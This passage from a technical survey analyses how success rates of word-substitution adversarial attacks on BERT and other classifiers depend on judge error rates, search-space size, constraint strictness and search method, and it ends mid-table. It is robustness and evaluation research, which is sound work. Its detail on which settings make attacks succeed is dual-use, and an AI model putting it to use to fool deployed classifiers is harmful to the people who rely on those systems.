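PWWS also shows the gap between label and meaning. About a third of its successes passed this check of meaning, whereas around 70% kept their label in the study by Zang and colleagues. The texts and target models may differ, but much of the difference is probably because keeping the meaning is a stricter test than keeping the label.

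GPT-4 and the human raters scored each output from 1 to 5. Their scores matched 72% of the time and were within one point 99% of the time, but a one-point difference can move an output across the cutoff between valid and invalid. GPT-4's rate is 5.5 percentage points below the human rate for A2T and 6.5 percentage points above it for the faster genetic attack. GPT-4 also places the faster genetic attack clearly ahead of PWWS, while the human raters place the two about equal.

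The cutoff score can affect the success rate more than the choice of judge does. Zhou and colleagues trained a much smaller model on about 12,000 outputs that GPT-4 had scored, and used it to rescore the attacks. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on short film reviews was 93.9% with no check, 50.3% when outputs had to score at least 2, and 16.0% when they had to score at least 3.

They also used the small model during the search, so that an attack had to reject any low-scoring text and keep looking. Averaged over four attacks on the same kind of review, the attacks found successes that GPT-4 accepted on 25.6% of inputs without this change and on 37.8% with it. Correcting the success rate after the search therefore tends to understate what an attack could do if it searched for valid texts from the start.

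But the small model had judged the attack successful on 52.3% of inputs, so GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of those successes. A search that tries many candidates against a judge will also find ones that the judge wrongly accepts. The final rate should therefore come from a different judge than the one that guided the search.

Newer papers still check validity in different ways. *Q-FAKER* (2025) combines automatic scores, ChatGPT and four human evaluators. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check whether an attack succeeds by changing the text's meaning, and the five attacks it tests on film reviews score between 60.6% and 66.2%. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly, so here too its own mistakes may account for some of the shortfall.

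### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it accepts.

Let α be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share α of the attempts, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. The other attempts make up 1 − α, and it accepts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

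expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A rule that counts every changed prediction as a success is a judge of this kind. It accepts every real success, so its TPR is 1. In the example with 60% validity, it also accepts 298 invalid outputs among the 413 attempts that didn't really succeed, so its FPR is 72%. The formula gives 1 × 0.52 + 0.72 × 0.48, which matches the reported 86.6% apart from rounding.

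*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to show how a judge's errors can make two systems appear to differ when they don't. In its example, both systems have a true success rate of 0.50, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The paper is about attacks on chat models, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers.

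The error rates behind this follow from the figures. When half the attempts are real successes, an accuracy of 0.80 means that TPR − FPR = 0.60. The expected rate is the average of TPR and FPR, so they add up to 0.92 for the first system and 1.20 for the second. That gives

- first system: TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16, expected rate 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- second system: TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30, expected rate 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

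The judge is stricter with the first system than with the second, and its overall accuracy doesn't show this. Using the same judge throughout therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The same problem arises when comparing attacks. In the human check by Zhou and colleagues, counting changed predictions has a false positive rate of about 64% for A2T and over 99% for BAE.

Even a judge with constant error rates distorts the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is 0.3 + 0.6α, which is too high when α is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. A true rate of 20% is measured as 42%, and one of 90% as 84%. Differences between attacks also shrink, so a true gap of ten points is measured as six.

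### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for α gives

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. The estimator requires TPR and FPR to differ. If they are equal, the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about α.

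In practice, TPR and FPR need to differ substantially, because the correction divides the sampling margin by their difference. A difference of 0.6 multiplies the margin by about 1.7, while a difference of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. Researchers also have to estimate TPR and FPR by comparing the judge with people on a sample of outputs, which adds uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the difference is small. If the reported rate is below the estimated FPR, the corrected rate α is negative.

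The error rates must also come from the system and attack under study. In the example of Chouldechova and colleagues, correcting each system's result with the error rates for that system gives the true success rate of 0.50 for both. Using the first system's error rates on the second gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 0.73, which is further from 0.50 than the uncorrected 0.60.

A judge that misses most real successes can make the reported success rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of automated customer agents, describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure people had found. If an attack judge caught a fifth of real successes and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 25%. A reported rate of zero would be almost uninformative unless people had checked some of the outputs the judge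 rejected.

Human panels make mistakes too, and the same formula can correct for them. The workers in the study by Zang and colleagues disagreed with 10% of the labels on unaltered sentences. If those labels were all correct, and the workers misjudged both valid and invalid altered sentences at the same 10% rate, then TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.1, and the measured range of 65.5% to 74.5% corresponds to a true valid share of about 69% to 81%. This is only a rough estimate, because altered sentences are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

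### When an attack can change the meaning

Some attackers have no reason to preserve the meaning of the whole text. A spammer only needs readers to understand the advertisement. Pasting three paragraphs of a novel below it changes the meaning of the whole message, and a similarity constraint might well reject the result. But the message is still spam, and a filter that lets it through has made an error.

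For other classifiers, the correct label doesn't depend on meaning. A detector of AI-generated text should give an AI-written essay the same label whatever the essay claims. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests rewrites meant to fool such detectors, and still checks their quality. It reports that at least 92% are fluent and faithful to the topic, based on three annotators reading 300 pairs. The detector would still be wrong if it misclassified one of the rest, though an attacker who wanted to hand in the essay might have no use for that rewrite.

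It also matters whether anyone will read the text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) argues that attacks on systems used by people should produce valid and natural text, because a garbled message has little effect on its readers even if it fools the model. This argument doesn't apply when a program acts on the prediction and nobody reads the text. For example, a seller who can change a few words in the reviews behind an automatic product score gains from every review the model switches to positive, whether or not the new wording is actually positive.

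For this seller, the relevant figure from the TextFooler run is the full 86.6%, including "imaginable". It measures how far an attacker can control BERT's output, not how often BERT is wrong. The changes still need some limit, because a seller who could rewrite the whole review would write a favourable one. The success rate would then be close to 100%, and highest against the most accurate classifier.

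## How the number of candidates and the strictness of the constraints change the rate

An attack's success rate usually rises when it considers more replacements for each word or accepts replacements that are less similar to the original, because it then has more texts to choose from. Against the same kind of model, one attack succeeds about 10% of the time with strict constraints and almost 90% with loose ones. The settings that papers report, such as the number of candidates per word, are a poor guide to how many texts the attack could choose from.

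### The size of the search space

Suppose a text has W words and the attack may try T candidates for each. Every position then has T + 1 options, because the attack can also leave the word alone. The options at different positions combine freely, which gives (T + 1)^W combinations. One of them is the original text, so the number of changed texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1,

the formula that Yoo and colleagues use. For a film review of 20 words:

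- with T = 10, the space holds 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20 texts
- with T = 50, it holds 51^20 − 1, or about 1.4 × 10^34 texts

For a 20-word text in which any word can be replaced or left unchanged, raising the number of candidates per word from 10 to 50 makes the search space about 21 trillion times larger. Even with 10 candidates per word, trying every combination would take over 20,000 years at a billion queries a second.

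Real attacks don't have the same number of candidates for every word. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives each word its own candidate set, which may be empty, and allows at most one replacement from each. If word i has n_i candidates, the size is

(n_1 + 1) × (n_2 + 1) × … × (n_W + 1) − 1.

If "Perfect performance by the actor" has four candidates for "perfect", two for "performance", three for "actor" and none for the other two words, the search space holds 5 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 4 − 1 = 59 texts besides the original.

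A limit on how many words may change shrinks the search space far more than a modest cut in T. If at most k words may change, the space contains the sum of C(W, j) × T^j texts for j from 1 to k, where C(W, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the W words. Zang and colleagues discard any result that changes more than 25% of the words, which for 20 words means a limit of five. With that limit, the space falls to about 1.6 billion texts for T = 10 and about 4.9 trillion for T = 50. Going from 10 to 50 candidates per word therefore multiplies the space by roughly 3,000 with the limit, compared with 21 trillion without it.

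### When a larger space must raise the rate

Suppose each input has a search space S and a larger space S′ that contains every text in S. Exhaustive search tries every text in the space, so it succeeds on an input exactly when the space contains at least one text that fools the model. Any such text in S is also in S′, so the attack succeeds with S′ on every input where it succeeds with S. The number of attempted inputs is the same in both cases, so the success rate with S′ is at least as high as with S.

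The proof requires one search space to contain the other, so having more candidates is not enough. Raising N, the number of neighbours that TextFooler considers for each word, meets this condition if nothing else changes, because a word's 50 nearest neighbours include its 10 nearest. Lowering a similarity threshold or dropping a constraint also meets it. Switching from WordNet to a word embedding does not meet it, even if the embedding supplies more words. Raising both N and the similarity threshold does not meet it either.

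BERT-Attack takes K predictions from BERT at each position, and raising K doesn't always keep all the earlier candidates. For a word that BERT doesn't split, the top 20 predictions include the top 10. But if BERT splits a word into two fragments, the attack combines the predictions for both and keeps only the K most natural combinations. It keeps 10 of 100 combinations when K = 10 and 20 of 400 when K = 20. Some of the original 10 may not be among those 20, because the 300 new combinations may include more natural ones.

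The proof also covers only whether an attack fools the model, not whether the resulting text is valid. An attack normally stops at the first text that fools the model. In a larger space, it may find an invalid text before it reaches a valid one that was also in the smaller space. The valid success rate can therefore fall as the space grows, even with exhaustive search.

A simple approximation gives an idea of how fast the rate could rise. If each of m candidate texts fools the model with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^m, and

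success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.01, this gives 9.6% for 10 candidates, 39.5% for 50 and 86.6% for 200. (The match with TextFooler's 86.6% is a coincidence.)

In practice these figures are too high, because candidates for the same input tend to succeed or fail together. If "flawless" doesn't change the label, "faultless" probably won't either, so trying it raises the success rate little. If all candidates for an input always succeeded or failed together, the success rate would stay at 1% however many there were.

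Inputs also differ in how easy they are to attack. Suppose every candidate has a 10% chance of succeeding on one review in ten, and no chance on the rest. The average p is still 0.01, but the success rate is 6.5% with 10 candidates, 9.9% with 50, and never more than 10% however many candidates there are.

The value of p also changes as the candidate set grows. If an attack takes the nearest neighbours first, the words it adds later are less similar to the original. Some of them may be more likely to change the label because they change the meaning, as "imaginable" did when it replaced "unthinkable".

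### Why greedy search can do worse with more candidates

Greedy search doesn't try every text, so the proof doesn't apply to it. For example, suppose a text has two replaceable words, A and B, and the classifier has two labels. The attack succeeds if the probability of the correct label falls below 0.50. The attack starts with one candidate for each word, a1 for A and b1 for B, and then gets a second candidate for A, a2.

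| Replacements in the text | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| b1 | 0.72 |
| a1 | 0.60 |
| a1 and b1 | 0.45 |
| a2 (new) | 0.55 |
| a2 (new) and b1 | 0.52 |

With the original candidates, greedy search substitutes a1, which lowers the probability to 0.60, then b1, which lowers it to 0.45, and the attack succeeds. When a2 is also a candidate, the search chooses it over a1 because it lowers the probability further, to 0.55. Substituting b1 then lowers it only to 0.52. The attack fails because it has changed both words and may not change either again.

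The successful combination of a1 and b1 is still in the space, so exhaustive search would find it. Beam search with a width of 2 would also find it, because it would carry both a1 and a2 into the second step. But a third candidate for A that scored 0.57 on its own could push a1 out of that beam too.

Extra candidates can hurt greedy search because the replacements interact. Adding b1 lowers the probability by 0.15 after a1 but by only 0.03 after a2. If each replacement lowered the probability by the same amount whatever the other replacements were, the best candidate for each word would belong to the best combination, and extra candidates could never hurt.

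Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, may be "approximately submodular". A problem is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that each replacement helps less when others are already in place. Greedy search often gets close to the best score on such problems, but it may still fail to change the label. The example has diminishing returns throughout, since b1 lowers the probability by 0.18 on its own and by less after either a1 or a2. Greedy search lowers the probability by 0.38 when 0.45 was possible, and the label stays the same.

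Adding candidates to a greedy attack can make it fail on some inputs where it previously succeeded, while succeeding on new ones. The success rate shows only the net change, which is almost always an increase in the published experiments.

### What happens when researchers loosen the settings

Jin and colleagues give no success rates for other values of TextFooler's N or word threshold, but they did rerun the attack against BERT without its sentence-similarity constraint. Their accuracies imply the following success rates:

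| Dataset | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 92.8% |
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 87.7% |
| SNLI | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| MultiNLI | 88.7% | 90.7% |

(In SNLI and MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.)

Removing the constraint raised the success rate only slightly, partly because the attack was already succeeding on most inputs. Removing it also made the replacements noticeably worse. In a review that mentions "melrose place", TextFooler changed "place" to "spot" with the constraint and to "mise" without it.

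Li and colleagues varied K, the number of candidate replacements for each word, in BERT-Attack. The success rate rose with K, while the similarity between original and altered texts fell by less than 2%. They conclude that the extra candidates are all reasonable, but the stable similarity score is weak evidence for this because it depends heavily on how many words the attack changes. In Jin and colleagues' text-classification results, the share of changed words accounts for 94% of the variation in similarity. A larger K may let the attack succeed with fewer but worse replacements, leaving the score about the same. BERT-Attack also filters out texts below a minimum similarity, which limits how far the average can fall.

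Li and colleagues also tested a smaller search space by rerunning BERT-Attack on MultiNLI without replacing any word that BERT splits into fragments. The success rate fell from 86.0% to 82.7%, as one would expect. Having fewer candidates also made the attack change more words, 9.3% instead of 7.9%, and lowered the similarity between the altered texts and the originals from 0.68 to 0.63.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed K with a cut-off on BERT's prediction score, so that a word with few plausible replacements would get a shorter list. On long film reviews, this reduced the average number of queries from 454 to 440 and the success rate from 87.5% to 86.4%. They take the drop in queries as a sign that the low-scoring candidates may not be meaningful. But some of those candidates did work, since the attack succeeded on ten fewer of the 1,000 reviews without them.

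The same pattern appears in attacks on large language models as well as older classifiers. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) tests a word-substitution attack on these models, varying how many words the attack may replace and how many synonyms it may try for each. The success rate rises with both settings if the text has enough words to change. The size of the effect differs between datasets because their texts differ in length. For example, an attack allowed to replace ten words can replace at most eight in an eight-word sentence.

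Zang and colleagues give the clearest figures for a looser search space, using the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. The attack takes a word's N nearest neighbours, drops any further away than a maximum distance δ, and keeps the K with the best language-model scores. Zang and colleagues raised N from 8 to 20, δ from 0.5 to 1 and K from 4 to 10, without changing the search method.

| Target model and dataset | Original settings | Looser settings |
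|---|---|---|
| LSTM, long film reviews | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| LSTM, single review sentences | 67.7% | 90.3% |
| LSTM, SNLI | 44.4% | 58.0% |
| BERT, long film reviews | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| BERT, single review sentences | 66.2% | 83.5% |
| BERT, SNLI | 44.3% | 62.9% |

The rate rose in all six cases, by 6 to 23 percentage points. The gains were smallest on the long reviews, where the attack had the least room to improve. Rates were also higher on longer texts under both settings, which fits the role of W in the size formula, although SNLI differs in task as well as text length.

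In the human checks described earlier, the looser settings lowered the share of successful attacks on single review sentences that were valid, which means much of the gain in success rate there came from invalid texts. This drop is very unlikely to be chance for BERT (p ≈ 0.0001), but it could be chance for the LSTM (p ≈ 0.2). All three settings changed together, so the experiment can't show which one contributed most to the higher success rate or the lower validity.

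The change in δ is hard to compare with TextFooler's threshold, because δ is a maximum distance and TextFooler sets a minimum cosine similarity. Morris and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. For vectors of length 1,

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

A maximum distance of 1 is therefore equivalent to a minimum similarity of 0.5, and a maximum distance of 0.5 to a minimum similarity of 0.875. But some attacks use the squared distance, and a maximum squared distance of 0.5 is equivalent to a minimum similarity of 0.75, the threshold Morris and colleagues list for the genetic attack. So the looser settings lowered the minimum similarity to 0.5 from either 0.875 or 0.75, depending on which distance the code used. If a paper reports only "a threshold of 0.5", the minimum similarity could be 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875.

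### What happens when researchers tighten them

TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' name for the stricter TextFooler described earlier, which requires similarities of at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and includes a grammar check. They also removed one of these three constraints at a time. All the success rates below are for attacks on BERT.

| Attack | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp | SNLI | MultiNLI |
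|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Without grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Without sentence similarity | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without word similarity | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The size of the drop on short film reviews depends on which TextFooler run is the baseline. The 86.6% exactly matches the rate implied by the accuracies Jin and colleagues published, so it probably comes from their run. Morris and colleagues got 91.1% when they ran TextFooler's constraints in their own software, which would make the drop 80.5 points instead of 76.0. Morris and colleagues also ran both attacks on the 9,595 reviews in the training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825.

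The word-similarity constraint matters most on every dataset. Without it, the rate on Yelp rises from 5.3% to 74.6%. On long film reviews it reaches 87.1%, slightly above TextFooler, even though the attack still has to pass a grammar check and a sentence threshold of 0.98. Text length is probably part of the reason. Replacing one word in a 215-word review barely changes the vector for the whole text, so a poor replacement can pass even a strict sentence threshold. The same replacement has more effect in a 20-word review, where the rate recovers only to 52.9%. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also recovers strongly on SNLI and MultiNLI, whose sentences are even shorter.

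Removing the grammar check adds at most 1.8 points to the attack success rate, but removing one constraint at a time understates the effect of any constraint that overlaps with another. If two constraints reject the same candidate, it stays rejected when only one of them is removed. LanguageTool found new errors in 28.3% of TextFooler's outputs on short film reviews, so the grammar check would probably matter much more in an attack with a loose word threshold.

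Overlap also explains why the separate effects don't add up to the full difference. On short film reviews, removing each of the three constraints separately raises the rate by 1.0, 18.1 and 42.3 points, or 61.4 in total, while TextFooler is 76.0 points above TFAdjusted. Some successful texts become available only when the attack loosens more than one constraint. To measure the effect of one constraint by itself, researchers would have to add it to an attack that has no others.

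Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when changes must preserve meaning and grammar. The low success rates support this conclusion for the attack they tested, but don't show that few valid adversarial examples exist, because a strict threshold rejects good replacements as well as bad ones. Two of the ten randomly chosen attacks they print illustrate this. In one, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the meaning, and TFAdjusted's constraints rightly excluded it. In the other, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Most readers would probably accept that change, but TFAdjusted found no successful attack on this review.

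*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) tested how well cosine similarity between word vectors separates good replacements from bad ones. It counts a replacement as valid if it is a synonym of the original word in the sense used in that sentence, and invalid if it is a synonym of another sense. For example, "luminous" would be an invalid replacement for "bright" in "a bright student". Similarity told the two kinds apart better than random guessing, but not nearly well enough to be a useful filter. Standard word vectors are the same in every sentence, so no threshold can take the sense into account. Raising the minimum similarity shrinks the candidate set but removes good candidates along with bad ones.

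### Counting the candidates that remain after filtering

TextFooler's N of 50 is an upper limit, because the attack's other filters reduce the set further. If only six neighbours of a word pass the threshold, raising N from 10 to 50 adds no candidates. If 80 pass, N limits the set to 50, so lowering the threshold has no effect. Two attacks can therefore have very different search spaces with the same N, or the same search space with different values of N.

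The order of the steps also affects how many candidates remain. TextFooler takes the 50 nearest neighbours and then removes those with the wrong part of speech, which may leave 20. An attack that checked the part of speech first and then took the 50 nearest could still have 50.

The actual search space can be much smaller than its nominal size, as TFAdjusted's query counts show. On short film reviews, it used an average of 27.1 queries. Ranking 20 words by deletion takes about 20 queries, leaving roughly seven for trying candidates. Nearly nine in ten of the attacks failed, and a failed attack has usually tried every candidate the constraints allow for every word it ranked, so seven is probably close to the total number available. At TextFooler's setting of 50 candidates per word, the nominal total for 20 words would be 1,000.

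This estimate works only when most attacks fail. A successful attack stops early, so its query count says little about how many candidates remained.

It is better to measure the number of candidates for each word than to use a single T. The researcher applies all the word-level filters to each word of each attacked text, counts the candidates that remain, and puts these counts into the product formula. The results span many orders of magnitude, so it is easier to compare texts or attacks by the sum of the logarithms, log(n_1 + 1) + … + log(n_W + 1), where n_i is the count for word i.

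When a constraint applies to the whole sentence, two replacements may each be acceptable alone but not together, so the product of the number of options for each word is only an upper limit on the size of the search space. To estimate the true size, the researcher can draw combinations at random, check what share satisfy the constraint, and multiply the product by that share. If 300 of 1,000 random combinations pass, the search space is about 30% of the upper limit. When almost none pass, the estimate needs a much larger sample.

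Texts with the same average number of candidates per word can have search spaces of very different sizes. Suppose a 20-word text has three candidates for every word. The search space contains 4^20 − 1, or about 1.1 trillion, texts. If three of the words have 20 candidates each and the other 17 have none, the average is still three, but the space contains only 21^3 − 1 = 9,260 texts.

Candidate counts really are this uneven. Zang and colleagues list the replacements that three sources offer for "pie" in one sentence. WordNet has none, the embedding method used by the genetic attack has six, and HowNet has 63. The embedding list includes "shoemaker". (It is also longer than the four words that the language-model step should keep, so it may show the candidates before that step. A count is useful only if the paper states which filters it comes after.)

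On single review sentences, the average number of replacements per word was 3.27 for the embedding method, 3.08 for WordNet and 10.97 for HowNet. The embedding method's nominal N was 8.

The number of candidates, even when counted accurately, doesn't show which of two search spaces is easier to attack unless one contains the other. WordNet offered slightly fewer replacements than the embedding method on these sentences, but with the same greedy search, its success rate against BERT was higher (64.6% compared with 56.2%).

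## Telling a better search method from a looser search space

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for their genetic attack. TextFooler also had looser constraints, so the higher rate could come from those, from a better search method or from both. Morris and colleagues point out that TextFooler accepts less similar replacement words than the genetic attack does, and that the two attacks filter whole sentences differently.

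Researchers developing a new attack often change both the search method and the search space, then compare the whole attack with older ones. Yoo and colleagues describe a more extreme case from 2019. The developers of an attack based on random sampling claimed that it beat the genetic attack, but only the genetic attack had a constraint to preserve the meaning of the text.

### Running every method in every space

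Running each search method in each search space, against the same target model and on the same inputs, separates the effect of the method from the effect of the space. Comparing two methods in two spaces takes four runs. In a table with a row for each method and a column for each space, differences within a column come from the method, and differences within a row come from the space.

Write r(A, S) for the success rate of method A in space S. If a new attack replaces method A with B and space S with S′, there are two ways to split its total gain, r(B, S′) − r(A, S):

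- changing the method first: [r(B, S) − r(A, S)] + [r(B, S′) − r(B, S)]
- changing the space first: [r(A, S′) − r(A, S)] + [r(B, S′) − r(A, S′)]

Both splits give the same answer only if B's advantage over A is the same in both spaces. Otherwise the method and the space interact, and no single number measures how much of the gain came from each.

Two methods with the same settings can still have different search spaces. The original genetic and swarm searches combined texts without checking whether the results satisfied the constraints. Yoo and colleagues added this check to both. If their genetic algorithm can't produce an acceptable combination in 20 retries, it keeps one of the two parent texts.

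If a constraint compares each new text with the text as altered so far, as in TextFooler's pseudocode, then whether it allows a text depends on the order of the changes. Two search methods could therefore have different search spaces under identical settings. Comparing every text with the original avoids this.

### Greedy and genetic search under two sets of constraints

Morris and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 short film reviews with two search methods, TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. They ran each method under TextFooler's constraints and under the much stricter constraints of TFAdjusted.

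| Search method | TFAdjusted's constraints | TextFooler's constraints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | 10.6% | 91.1% | 80.5 points |
| Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 95.0% | 83.0 points |
| Difference | 1.4 points | 3.9 points | |

Loosening the constraints raised the success rate by more than 80 points, while changing the search method raised it by only 1.4 or 3.9. Genetic search had the higher success rate in both columns, reversing the ranking the original papers suggested. Its advantage doesn't seem to come from producing worse texts, since under the strict constraints people gave both methods' outputs an average of about 4.1 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

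The 3.9-point lead is too large to be due to the choice of reviews. If both methods attempted all 1,000, greedy search failed on 89 and genetic search on 50. Even in the weakest case for a difference, where no review defeated both methods, McNemar's test gives 39²/139 = 10.9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. The 1.4-point lead is less certain, because it is significant only if greedy search alone succeeded on no more than 18 reviews, and that number can't be worked out from the published totals. Genetic search is also randomised, and the paper gives only one rate for each setting.

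When the success rate is already high, a difference in percentage points understates how much the search method matters. Under TextFooler's constraints, genetic search lowered the failure rate from 8.9% to 5.0%, so it succeeded on at least 44% of the reviews where greedy search failed, though it needed many more queries. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, only about seven candidates remained for a typical review, so almost any search method can try most of them.

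The 80-point difference is between TFAdjusted and TextFooler, while the original comparison was between TextFooler and the genetic attack. The table has no column for the genetic attack's own constraints, so it shows that greedy search wasn't the better method, but not how much of the original gap the constraints caused.

### Three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues ran a larger comparison of ten search methods in three search spaces. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 500 short film reviews and 1,000 Yelp reviews, and BERT alone on 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs. Every method could change each word at most once.

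The three search spaces take their candidate replacements from a counter-fitted word embedding, WordNet and HowNet. The table shows seven of the search methods against BERT. Random order is a control that replaces words without ranking them. Ranking by masking hides each word in turn, as BERT-Attack does.

| Search method | Yelp, embedding | Yelp, WordNet | Yelp, HowNet | Film, embedding | Film, WordNet | Film, HowNet |
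|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 17.6% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| Ranking by masking | 33.2% | 55.3% | 92.3% | 17.8% | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 58.2% | 95.1% | 21.0% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 21.8% | 65.8% | 81.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 21.8% | 65.6% | 80.0% |
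| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 21.8% | 65.4% | 82.4% |

On Yelp, the search space affects the success rate more than the search method does. Plain greedy search succeeds on 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of reviews depending on the space, a range of 53.7 points. Within the embedding space, the ten search methods range from 29.9% for random order to 47.2% for particle swarm. This 17.3-point difference is still large, since particle swarm succeeds on over 50% more reviews than random order.

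The differences between columns can't be attributed to size alone, because the search spaces also have different constraints. The embedding space requires a minimum similarity between word vectors and a minimum BERTScore. HowNet has the BERTScore minimum but no word threshold, and WordNet uses the Universal Sentence Encoder instead of BERTScore. All the minimums are 0.9, but 0.9 isn't equally strict on every measure. None of the three spaces is known to contain another, so the earlier proof about larger spaces doesn't apply. Isolating the effect of the word source would require running HowNet and WordNet under the same sentence constraint.

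Which search space gives the higher success rate can also depend on the search method. On the film reviews, ranking by masking does slightly worse with HowNet than with WordNet (53.6% compared with 55.6%), while beam search does far better with HowNet (81.2% compared with 65.8%). Switching from ranking by masking with WordNet to beam search with HowNet would raise the success rate by 25.6 points, but how much of that rise is attributed to each change depends on which is made first. Changing the method first adds 10.2 points, and then changing the space adds 15.4. Changing the space first lowers the rate by 2.0 points, and then changing the method adds 27.6.

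HowNet's two-point deficit is ten reviews out of 500, which could be chance. But with HowNet, beam search gains 27.6 points over ranking by masking, compared with 10.2 with WordNet, and the difference between those gains is far too large to be chance.

The PWWS row suggests why. Ranking by masking measures how much the model relies on a word, but not whether any of the word's replacements will help. PWWS ranking takes the replacements into account, and with HowNet this alone raises the rate from 53.6% to 73.6%. With WordNet it adds only 2.6 points. HowNet probably has useful replacements for words that the model doesn't seem to rely on much, and ranking by masking leaves those words until late. By then, the search has made changes it can't undo. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since ranking by masking does better with HowNet than with WordNet on Yelp and against the LSTM.

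Search methods differ least when the search space contains very few or very many texts that fool the model. On SNLI, where short sentences and the strict embedding space leave few such texts, all ten methods, including random order, score between 18.3% and 20.1% against BERT. On Yelp with HowNet, where there are many, plain greedy search, beam search and particle swarm all exceed 93%.

This also means that the small effect of search that Morris and colleagues found isn't a general result. Yoo and colleagues tested the same two methods, ranking by deletion and the genetic algorithm, against BERT on the same kind of review. The genetic algorithm led by 4.8 points in the embedding space, 11.6 with WordNet and 26.4 with HowNet.

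Two search methods can produce texts of different quality even in the same search space. Yoo and colleagues compared outputs on the inputs that every method had attacked successfully. For BERT on Yelp in the embedding space, beam search with a width of 8 changed 3.2% of the words on average, and particle swarm changed 6.6%. Particle swarm has the higher success rate there, but a reader who cares about preserving the original text might prefer beam search.

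### Splitting the gain of one attack

The swarm attack by Zang and colleagues changed both the source of candidates and the search method. One of their baselines was PWWS, which pairs WordNet with greedy search. They also ran the two mixed combinations, so it is possible to work out where the gain came from. These are their rates against BERT:

| Texts | WordNet, greedy | WordNet, swarm | HowNet, greedy | HowNet, swarm |
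|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single review sentences | 64.6% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| Long film reviews | 73.0% | 96.2% | 80.5% | 98.7% |

On single sentences, the new attack gains 26.6 points over PWWS. If we change the search method first and then the search space, the method adds 16.3 points and the space adds 10.3. In the reverse order, they add 16.4 and 10.2. The order makes almost no difference, so it is reasonable here to attribute about three-fifths of the gain to the search method.

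On long reviews, the total gain is similar, at 25.7 points, but changing the search method adds 23.2 points if it's done before changing the search space and 18.2 if it's done after. Part of the reason is that success rates can't exceed 100%. Once swarm search has reached 96.2% with WordNet, switching to HowNet can add at most 3.8 points, however good its candidates are.

The search method contributes more than the search space on both kinds of text, whereas Morris and colleagues found the opposite. But they compared a very strict set of constraints with a very loose one, while the WordNet and HowNet spaces differ much less. The share of a gain that comes from the search method therefore depends on which spaces the researchers compare.

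Zang and colleagues also tried the genetic algorithm, but its figures with HowNet are unusable. All six are identical to the figures for particle swarm with the embedding space. Two different attacks wouldn't give the same rates on three datasets and two target models, so this is almost certainly a copying error.

### Testing in the baseline's own space

Running every method in every space takes a lot of computation. A new search method can be tested with fewer runs by putting it into each older attack's search space and comparing it with that attack's own search. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) does this with a search method designed to save queries. The method scores words partly with a separate model that the attacker trains, and it groups similar replacements so that it queries the target with only one from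 each group.

The results below are for BERT on 1,000 long film reviews. Each row uses one attack's search space.

| Search space | Original search | New search |
|---|---|---|
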